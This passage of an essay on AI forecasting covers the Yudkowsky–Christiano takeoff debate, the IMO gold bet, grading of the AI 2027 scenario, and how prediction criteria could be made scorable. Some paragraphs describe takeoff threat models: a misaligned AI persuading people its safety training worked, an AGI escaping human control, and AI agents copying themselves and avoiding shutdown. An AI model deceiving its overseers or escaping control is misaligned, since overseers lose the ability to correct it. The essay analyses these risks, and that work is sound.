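Bensinger is right that a rule strict enough to exclude the successes must exclude the failures too. But the four requirements are matters of degree. Garfinkel's two oldest examples include dates that have passed, so they come closer to meeting the requirements than Yudkowsky's claim about the 2008 debate does.

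The bigger problem with informal predictions is who selects them. Suppose two people each make 20 yes-or-no predictions, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, no better than chance. If each chooses which six to show, both will almost always have six successes, so readers can learn almost nothing from the list. If somebody else had chosen the six before the results were known, six successes out of six would be about 7.5 times as likely for the better forecaster.

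Critics also choose which predictions to cite. A critic who searched the same 20 predictions for six failures would find them 98% of the time if the worse forecaster had made the predictions and 58% of the time if the better one had, so finding six is only weak evidence of which forecaster made them. A few clear failures are enough to support Garfinkel's conclusion that Yudkowsky's record is mixed, but they can't show how he compares with people whose old writing nobody has searched.

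Commenters on Jotto999's post picked evidence both for and against Yudkowsky. One recalled that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. Another found a register of bets that listed two losses for him and no wins. A third pointed out that he had made one of those bets at 20 to one, so he could lose it without having misjudged anything.

Outside judges can remove some of this bias. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess predictions from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and found the predictions surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own scoring of them very inaccurate. Outside judges still have to turn vague statements into testable ones, and Armstrong and colleagues warn against interpreting an opponent's claims broadly and one's own narrowly.

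Christiano had taken over Hanson's side of the argument, which makes his concessions to Yudkowsky more credible than Yudkowsky's own claims. In the comments on Jotto999's post, he wrote that Yudkowsky's view in 2008 seemed better overall than Hanson's. He thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether developers would need separate engineering for each subject. But he denied that Yudkowsky had clearly done better on foom, and complained that Yudkowsky kept presenting himself as better at prediction and using this claim to dismiss other people's arguments.

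Christiano also argued at length with habryka about small teams, then called this kind of discussion "pretty unproductive" and said it mostly reinforced Jotto999's point that people should actually predict something. He and Yudkowsky had managed to agree on one bet, about the Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano expected its result to be "mostly noise".

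## Predictions made with numbers: the Olympiad bet and AI 2027

The Olympiad bet began in the 2021 exchange, when Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if AI made startling progress in proving theorems in 2023 and then won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils, in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%. Unlike most of their disagreements, this one was about an event with a date and a published score.

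### The terms and the result

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote down both forecasts and said in advance how he would react to the result. Yudkowsky would win if an AI that existed before the contest reached gold standard at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, within the contestants' time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano had raised his first guesses after looking up old problems and medal cutoffs, because AI had four attempts and needed only one year in which the problems happened to suit a machine.

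He gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which usually meant problem 6, the last one. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was on geometry, or if problem 6 was on algebra and problem 3 was on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results within days of each other. As Willison noted, both scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing problem 6. About 8% of human contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). The IMO's president confirmed Google DeepMind's score in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad*.

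A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached only silver standard, with 28 points, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. The company missed gold by one point in 2024, when the cutoff was 29, and just reached it in 2025, when the cutoff was 35.

The wording of the bet could still have caused a dispute over the deadline. Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a prediction market on the bet, includes a comment in which Christiano discusses the issue. Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, but the terms required it before the 2025 contest. If AI had first reached that level in October, Yudkowsky would have won under the first wording and lost under the second. Both companies' systems reached it in July, so the difference didn't matter, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's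 side had won.

Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up. Problem 6 in 2025 was on combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and both systems failed it. Google DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, but it was on algebra that year. Problem 3, on combinatorics, counted as the hardest instead, and they failed it. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem, so nobody can compare the two men's forecasts on it.

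A former IMO silver medallist who commented on Christiano's post came very close to predicting the eventual result. Using the 2015 problems as an example, they argued that an AI might score 35 points without being remotely able to solve a problem 6 on combinatorics. But they had in mind programs specialised for geometry and certain kinds of equation, whereas the systems that won gold were general language models.

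### How much the bet is worth

Yudkowsky's forecast gave an AI gold at least twice the probability that Christiano's did, so the result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit, so he would have needed about eight such results to offset one gold.

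The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The table treats the two men's limits as exact probabilities and adds two forecasts from the comments on Christiano's post.

| Forecast | Chance of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
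| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| A commenter going on intuition | 30% | 0.49 |
| Prediction market, early 2022 | 40% | 0.36 |

The market had stood at 58% until a commenter who thought that far too high bet it down to 40%. Another participant believed that most people working on deep learning would have given a probability above 16%. So Yudkowsky beat Christiano even though his own forecast was too low, and people could think gold more likely than he did without accepting his theory of takeoff.

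Christiano at first wrote that a reader who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight if Yudkowsky won the bet. A commenter objected that neither had put much effort into the question, and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed. The smaller figure seems more reasonable, because the two-to-one ratio compares quick estimates about a mathematics contest, and those estimates came only partly from each man's view of AI.

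Christiano said that gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That adjustment is right only if gold is about 2.3 times as likely when a hard takeoff is coming as when it isn't. Combined with his 8% forecast for gold, this implies about a 13% chance of gold if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't, so gold would have surprised him either way.

In the same post he explained why the bet would provide little evidence for or against his main arguments. There was hardly any trend in theorem proving to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so a sudden gain would not contradict his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. Theorem proving also had little economic importance, so the bet couldn't test his prediction of heavy investment before AI transforms the world.

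These reasons are persuasive. Two rival companies also reached gold with the same score in the same week, which hardly suggests that one project was about to pull far ahead of the others. The result is better evidence about timing. Christiano had said such a result might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. After the bet was over, one commenter admitted losing track of what the disagreement was about, and recalled that people used to confuse slow timelines with a smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

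A larger set of bets would have helped only modestly. During the 2021 exchange, Christiano imagined eight bets on events to which he gave a 4% chance each and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of the events happened, the result would favor Christiano by a factor of two. If exactly one happened, it would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6.

They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and Christiano didn't. Yudkowsky suggested ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training a single model, and the four-year doubling of world output. Christiano didn't expect the programmers' salaries, and expected the training spending only after people had faced the main danger from AI. He was willing to bet on growth, but conceded that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until right before the end of the world.

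### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development with many dates and figures. In it, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher in the group, had written a similar forecast in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises that earlier forecast highly, but notes that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025 as he predicted, and that the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't come.

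When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was later. Astral Codex Ten's introduction describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast. The group therefore expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario, and only a large shortfall would count much against the group's forecast. One reader found the scenario annoying to evaluate for this reason.

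In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the group's own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. They found that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
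| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score rose by 2.5 points from 72%, instead of the predicted 13. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research also did badly, mainly because the AI Futures Project had started with too high a figure. The group explained to a reader that it had published before METR released the results of a trial in which software developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools.

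The overall grade depends on the method of averaging. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure, from averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less central. In July 2026, with more data, they revised their estimate to about 75%.

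The score for a single measurement could depend on which forecast curve it was compared with. METR's figure for the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI 2027 group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in a graph the group had published with an error.

The descriptive predictions did better. Most were on schedule, though some were easy. Lifland and Kokotajlo admitted that one long passage, about training a model to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. Their clearest descriptive miss was the size of the leading company's advantage, and that miss counts slightly against a local takeoff. The other grades cover a period before AI had fully automated coding, so the scenario's takeoff, which goes from that point to superintelligence in about a year, remains untested.

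Most forecasters instead underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. AI 2027 also overestimated progress, but anyone who trusted the superforecasters instead would probably have been further off.

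### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project kept revising its dates. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates.

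Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

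They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, based on METR's doubled pace and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, a worse miss than Christiano's on the Olympiad. To their credit, they reported it prominently and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

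They based the new forecast on several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the growth in the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because every method assumes that a recent trend will continue, and the project warns that staff may overstate their gains.

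They also kept their old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later. Filtering simulations is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but here it relies on rare outcomes from a model that had just failed badly. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

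### Why the same scenario looks both late and early

Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and Mowshowitz read METR's findings as several months ahead. Less than two weeks later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that AI was far behind the scenario. He compared the task lengths in AI 2027 with those that OpenAI and Google had measured on real in-house work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

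The two sides are measuring different things. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and Naam looked at what models at two other companies could already do. Models can be less capable than a forecast predicted and still be improving faster than it predicted. The AI Futures Project reported something similar, with its July figure of 75% putting progress behind the scenario and its November figure putting the speed-up ahead of it.

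In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software supplies half to two-thirds of AI progress and computing power the rest, as in Cotra's examples, overall progress becomes 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues derived a figure of 1.7 from METR's study. Their figure is for overall progress, so it is ahead of the scenario even though it is below 1.9.

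Naam's comparison depends on the kind of task. METR's benchmarks consist mostly of well-defined tasks with answers a computer can check, while work inside a company is messier. Naam estimated from benchmark scores that the best model on 1 September could do 26.7-hour tasks. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Some of the tasks that staff give to AI may be impossible, which would also make the 80% success rate harder to reach. Naam discusses this objection. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% were, it could not reach 80% at all.

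Using benchmark tasks shrinks the gap but doesn't remove it. A central version of the AI 2027 forecast has AI doing 120-hour tasks, about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. At that rate, 26.7 hours in September would grow to 120 hours in May 2027, nearly five months late. The scenario would therefore be about five months ahead of events on this measure, although it would be about five months behind them on the other.

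Neither side seems to have picked its measure after seeing a convenient result. Lifland and colleagues had already said in August that task length had "huge weaknesses" for forecasting, partly because nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete for coding to count as fully automated. They preferred to track how much AI speeds up programmers. Naam had compared measured progress with AI 2027 in September, before METR published its study.

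The speed-up bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than task length does. But it comes from an index made up mostly of tests with checkable answers, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Research also takes judgement, and when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. If that weakness lasts, progress on the index could overstate how close AI is to running research by itself.

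Naam's figures cover more of this messy work but don't include Anthropic, the company where METR found the speed-up. He acknowledges the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead, and complains that it hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Comparable figures from Anthropic would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of company and how much from the choice of task.

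## What stricter resolution criteria would have looked like

Naam and the AI Futures Project could reach opposite verdicts on AI 2027 because nobody had settled beforehand which measurement would decide the matter. A resolution criterion settles it, by fixing in advance what evidence, by what date, makes a prediction true or false. Jotto999 wanted forecasters to record clearly worded predictions with probabilities attached. Predictions about takeoff need somewhat more, because the event may never come, and if it does come people may be in no position to check. They need:

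- a measure, with a named source for the figures
- a threshold on that measure
- a start event that sets the clock running, so that nobody can say afterwards that the real takeoff hasn't begun
- a time window
- a probability from each side, since an outcome that both sides expected favours neither
- a judge whom both sides accept
- a rule for missing data, in case a company keeps its figures secret, a test becomes too easy or the start event never happens

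### Christiano's doubling test

Among predictions about takeoff itself, Christiano's doubling test comes closest to meeting these requirements. The measure is world output and the thresholds are exact. The test needs no start event, because the result depends only on whether output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one year. Christiano gave a slow takeoff about two chances in three. Yudkowsky thought a four-year doubling very unlikely but gave no number.

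A judge would still have to fill some gaps. If output doubles in one year, it will normally have at least doubled over the four years ending with that year too, so the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. AI Impacts had a similar problem when it looked for historical precedents. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that, which resembles a fast takeoff on a much longer timescale. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before a decline, so AI Impacts decided the case didn't technically count.

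Prices cause more problems. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and economists measure output by how many fixed baskets of both the world can afford. Measured output rises by about 82% if AI makes its half ten times cheaper, and by about 100% if AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes measured output, because the other half of the basket costs as much as before.

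About a month after Christiano's essay appeared, Metaculus turned the test into a public question, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), with a judge and a final date of 1 January 2050. In April 2025, the question's 221 forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. WilliamKiely (2020) posed a companion question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, about any four-year doubling before 2050, and forecasters gave that only a 43% chance.

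Taken literally, the two figures contradict each other, since a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling and so can't be more likely than one. They are consistent if forecasters took the 57% to mean the chance of a slow takeoff if output doubles quickly. The chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 would then be about 25% (0.57 × 0.43) and the chance of a fast one about 18%, leaving a 57% chance that neither happens and the test can't be scored by then.

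### Losing control before output moves

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that even a perfectly worded criterion based on economic output would measure the wrong thing. In his view, what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and this could come years before or after output speeds up.

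He described several ways it could come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could still direct a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy takes time because it requires new factories and robots, whereas conquest can be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A misaligned AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the right people that its safety training had worked and that the remaining critics were paranoid. Rival powers might also hoard their best AI instead of selling its services.

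Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against leaning on this analogy, and later said he took seriously an objection Christiano had to it.

Christiano also told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy each generation, and output could grow, in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his position. Metaculus forecasters also expect a lag. Their central estimate is that output will first jump 25% above its previous peak about 3.4 years after AGI, with a range from a year and a half before AGI to almost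 14 years after it. This estimate appears in a list of related forecasts beside the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020).

Regulation could also hold growth back. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that some people always expected governments to keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. They can see AI tools become very powerful and still concede nothing to the gradual view, because the tools aren't making everybody rich.

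The doubling test can therefore give the wrong answer in both directions. Kokotajlo imagined a world with plenty of warnings, many competing developers and widespread alarm, in which output growth nonetheless goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. That would count as fast under the test. He also imagined a government that requisitions the country's computing centres and builds an AGI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon escapes human control, but it is so expensive that output still doubles in four years first, so the takeoff would count as slow. Kokotajlo put the odds of a fast takeoff at about 70% on an intuitive definition and about 85% on the doubling test.

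He proposed to define a slow takeoff by five conditions in the period before the point of no return: smaller failures that serve as warnings, a variety of AI systems, widespread awareness of the risk, many leading projects, and a world already growing strange. He admitted that this was "not a definition with precise resolution criteria" and said he preferred it to an exact definition of something less important. His choice is reasonable for planning how to respond to AI but poor for scoring predictions, because two people could look at 2026 and disagree about whether the world is strange enough. A panel chosen in advance could grade each condition from one to ten, which would at least settle who decides.

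The objection also matters less when the test is used to score Christiano. He predicted that growth would come before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, so he would be wrong if people lost control while output was still on trend. The original wording gives no way to record that result, but one extra clause would have fixed this by counting the takeoff as fast if a named panel found that people had lost control before either doubling.

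### Four claims rewritten as questions

The table turns four of the debate's claims into questions that someone could have asked in 2021 or, with small changes, in 2008. Nobody asked or answered them in this form, and all the percentages are guesses based on what each camp wrote at the time. The start event is the day a panel finds that one developer's AI can do all of that developer's AI research without people. If that hasn't happened by 2050, the questions are void.

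| Claim | Reconstructed question | Sudden view | Gradual view | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within three months of the start event, will AI outperform the best human experts in all of 20 listed fields? | 70% | 15% | 2% |
| Concentration | Within a year of the start event, will the leader be more than five years ahead of the second developer, counted in progress at the old pace? | 75% | 15% | 2% |
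| Warning | In the last full calendar year before the start event, will worldwide sales of AI models and services exceed $1 trillion? | 15% | 75% | 80% |
| Smoothness | Before the start event, will any new model be more than a year ahead of the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete? | 50% | 15% | 15% |

The speed criterion's three-month limit is generous to Yudkowsky, whose original wording was "weeks or hours", though a two-year takeoff would still count as a no. The gradual view's 15% probability of a yes follows Christiano, who said he gave perhaps 10% to 20% to the kind of takeoff Yudkowsky imagined. The sudden view's probability is 70%, so a yes would favour it over the gradual view by almost five to one.

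The clock has not started, because AI still can't handle the most important parts of model training alone. Davidson's clock starts earlier, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guessed that going from 20% to 100% would take 10,000 times more effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would take four years, or less if AI helps. AI may well have passed the 20% mark already, but Yudkowsky could fairly say that his clock starts much later.

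**Concentration.** Hanson found it hard to picture "one AI project zooming vastly ahead of others". A test of this would need to measure the leader's lead in progress at the old pace, because the number of calendar months since the leader passed its rival's current level can miss a sudden acceleration. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and then runs at 100 times the old pace for three weeks, while its rival carries on as before. The rival is now at a level the leader passed two months ago, so the lead in calendar months is unchanged. Measured in progress at the old pace, the lead has grown to almost six years.

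This question hasn't started either, but early evidence from public models favours Hanson. The AI Futures Project put the top US company's lead at two months or less in late 2025. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, had scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Moonshot had also promised to let anyone download the model. The ranking leaves out models that companies haven't released, where a runaway lead would probably appear first.

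Christiano expected AI revenue to be in the trillions by the time things got "crazy", while Yudkowsky expected world output "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". The question on warning sets its threshold at the bottom of Christiano's range and excludes chip sales to avoid double counting. Sceptics would probably also answer yes, since they expect full automation of research to come late, if ever. The question therefore distinguishes between the two takeoff camps, but its answer would provide little evidence about whether an explosion will happen.

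Gradualists should now feel least comfortable about this question. If the start event came in 2027, 2026 would be the year that counts. The leading company's annualised revenue was about $20 billion in late 2025, so it would have had to grow fiftyfold to reach $1 trillion by itself. An answer of no would favour the sudden view by 85 to 25, or more than three to one. If the start event comes in 2032, revenue may well be high enough.

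**Smoothness.** In 2021 Yudkowsky expected "various jumps" in AI's ability to code, while Christiano had written of "a continuous acceleration". This disagreement can already be tested with AI Impacts' method, which counts how many years a result is ahead of trend. In early 2026 a newsletter, *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 870 minutes when the trend predicted 446. If task length doubles every four to seven months, the model was four to seven months ahead, short of the year required to count as a jump.

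The measurement is too imprecise to rely on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the upper bound for the preceding model, Opus 4.5, at 2.3 times the central estimate, a larger factor than the jump. On METR's older tasks, the upper bound was 4.4 times the central estimate. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

Stricter criteria would also have to say how often to refit the trend, because the rate of progress can change. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, against about threefold a year before 2024. At the newer rate, AI makes about 2.1 years of progress at the old rate each year, so after one year it is more than a year ahead of the old trend even if no single model made a jump.

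Lewis (2026) raises a deeper difficulty in *General capability*. Measuring the size of a jump requires a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer, and no measure of AI ability works like that. If task length were such a scale, he notes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same history looks like a fairly straight line. Lewis regards the two as essentially the same graph with the vertical axis stretched.

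Counting in months ahead of trend avoids part of this problem, because stretching the axis moves the trend and the new result together. But someone still has to choose the axis on which to draw a straight line before extending it. For a scorable question, both sides choosing the axis before they see the next model matters more than choosing the right one.

### Why good questions may still go unanswered

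Someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to make an ordinary bet on it, because they wouldn't be alive to spend the winnings. The usual remedy is to pay that person first. For example, an optimist could pay $100 now, and the pessimist would repay $150 in 2030 if people are still around. A pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% expects to repay $75 on average, while an optimist who puts it at 5% expects to get back about $142, so ignoring interest, both should like the deal. But the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay, and the bet only tests whether the world ends by 2030, not how fast AI improves.

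Companies hold most of the decisive data. METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the conclusion.

Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" shows how much the choice of judge matters. According to Cotra, progress must double from its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more computing power. That is more exact than most forecasts in the debate, but Anthropic decides when it has met the threshold. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's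 report that it had already done so.

An outside evaluator with full access could settle such questions without publishing secrets. Both sides would agree on the wording beforehand, and the evaluator would publish only its answer and how confident it was. METR's access to Anthropic shows that something like this is possible. But METR's estimate of the speed-up covered a wide range, so even an evaluator with full access might only be able to give a probability in answer to a yes-or-no question.

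A test also can't show which of the best models is better, or how fast they are improving, once they get nearly everything right. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that measurement was getting harder, even though METR had added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR had also added some tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, and models still did worse than people on these.

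Replacing outdated tests can distort measured progress, because people design new ones to separate the models of the day. Lewis argues that if AI were slowing down, new tests that spread small differences over a wide range of scores could make progress look steady, while tests that compress large differences into a narrow range could hide an acceleration. A question meant to last ten years should therefore name an organisation to choose the successor test and require the same models to take both the old and new tests for a while.

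Some forecasters won't give numbers, and some of their reasons are good. A precise figure suggests more knowledge than its author has, and people will quote it for years without the caveats. Yudkowsky also distrusted his own stated probabilities and worried that dates would harm readers. Whoever writes the questions can also choose what gets tested, and a person who claims only to know where things end up may have nothing to say about revenue in 2025. Sceptics have a similar reason. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread as gradually as electricity did, say no one can reasonably foresee where that process will eventually lead.

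People like this can still say which of two events they expect first, as Hanson did with Cyc and ordinary writing, or name an outcome that would surprise them. If they won't do either, they may still be right about AI, but they shouldn't later claim that events confirmed their forecasts.

### Opponents who worked together

Another remedy is for opponents to write the questions together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over eight weeks in spring 2023. The institute recruited 11 experts on AI who were worried about it and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, which is related to takeoff speed but not the same question.

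The groups talked, read each other's arguments and summarised them well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the worried group's small shift was only partly due to the debate, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started to give AI risk after GPT-4.

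Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 make a yes look much more likely than in 2023, although the answer depends on what the evaluators find.

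Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, so the revenue question above may do little to change minds about catastrophe. One of the more informative cruxes was whether people's own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information, though some may simply follow their peers.

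The two groups agreed more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This four-century gap concerns what follows powerful AI, so it is very close to a disagreement about takeoff, and no question that resolves by 2030 could do much to settle it.

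Small shifts in belief are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among surveyed scholars who had taken part in one, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried something similar with three members of the AI 2027 team. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had earlier explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the statement they then wrote for Asterisk, lists what they agreed on, including that AI would probably saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years but might still be unable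 to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website in 2029.

Because both sides expect the same things over the next few years, what happens in those years can't show which side is right. The group said it was working on measures that could distinguish the two views. A reader suggested asking what would follow if AI did 60% to 70% of research tasks by 2027 while people still supplied the creative ideas. METR later found something close to this at Anthropic.

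Some of the points both sides agreed on have also become doubtful. Both expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". After the mathematical results of 2026, that forecast looks far too cautious, though mathematics may not count as science for this purpose. They also agreed that automating part of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's policy uses the word "dramatically" for a doubling, and METR's central estimate is about a doubling. The joint statement gave no number, so its signatories could say they had meant something larger.

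### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the years to 2029

Two unresolved forecasts now come close to what the debate has lacked. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel summarizes Erdil as giving about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo as giving more than 50%. A year earlier, Kokotajlo had joined the statement that AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029.

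The terms change even within the interview. Erdil himself said 10% to 20% "over the next three years", which from late November 2026 runs almost to the end of 2029. He was referring specifically to a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI on a fixed stock of chips and data. As an example of the scale, he mentioned ten years of progress in six months, which is 20 times the normal pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about twice the normal pace. Kokotajlo's forecast assumed that nobody substantially slows the AI companies down.

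A tighter version would fix the deadline at 31 December 2028, list the fields in which AI must beat every expert, require a pace of progress at least 20 times that of 2024 without a matching rise in computing power, and name a judge with access to the companies. It would be void if governments or the companies paused development. The table shows what each possible outcome would mean. It uses 20% for Erdil and 50% for Kokotajlo, the lowest figure he could have meant.

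| Outcome by the end of 2028 | What it would show |
|---|---|
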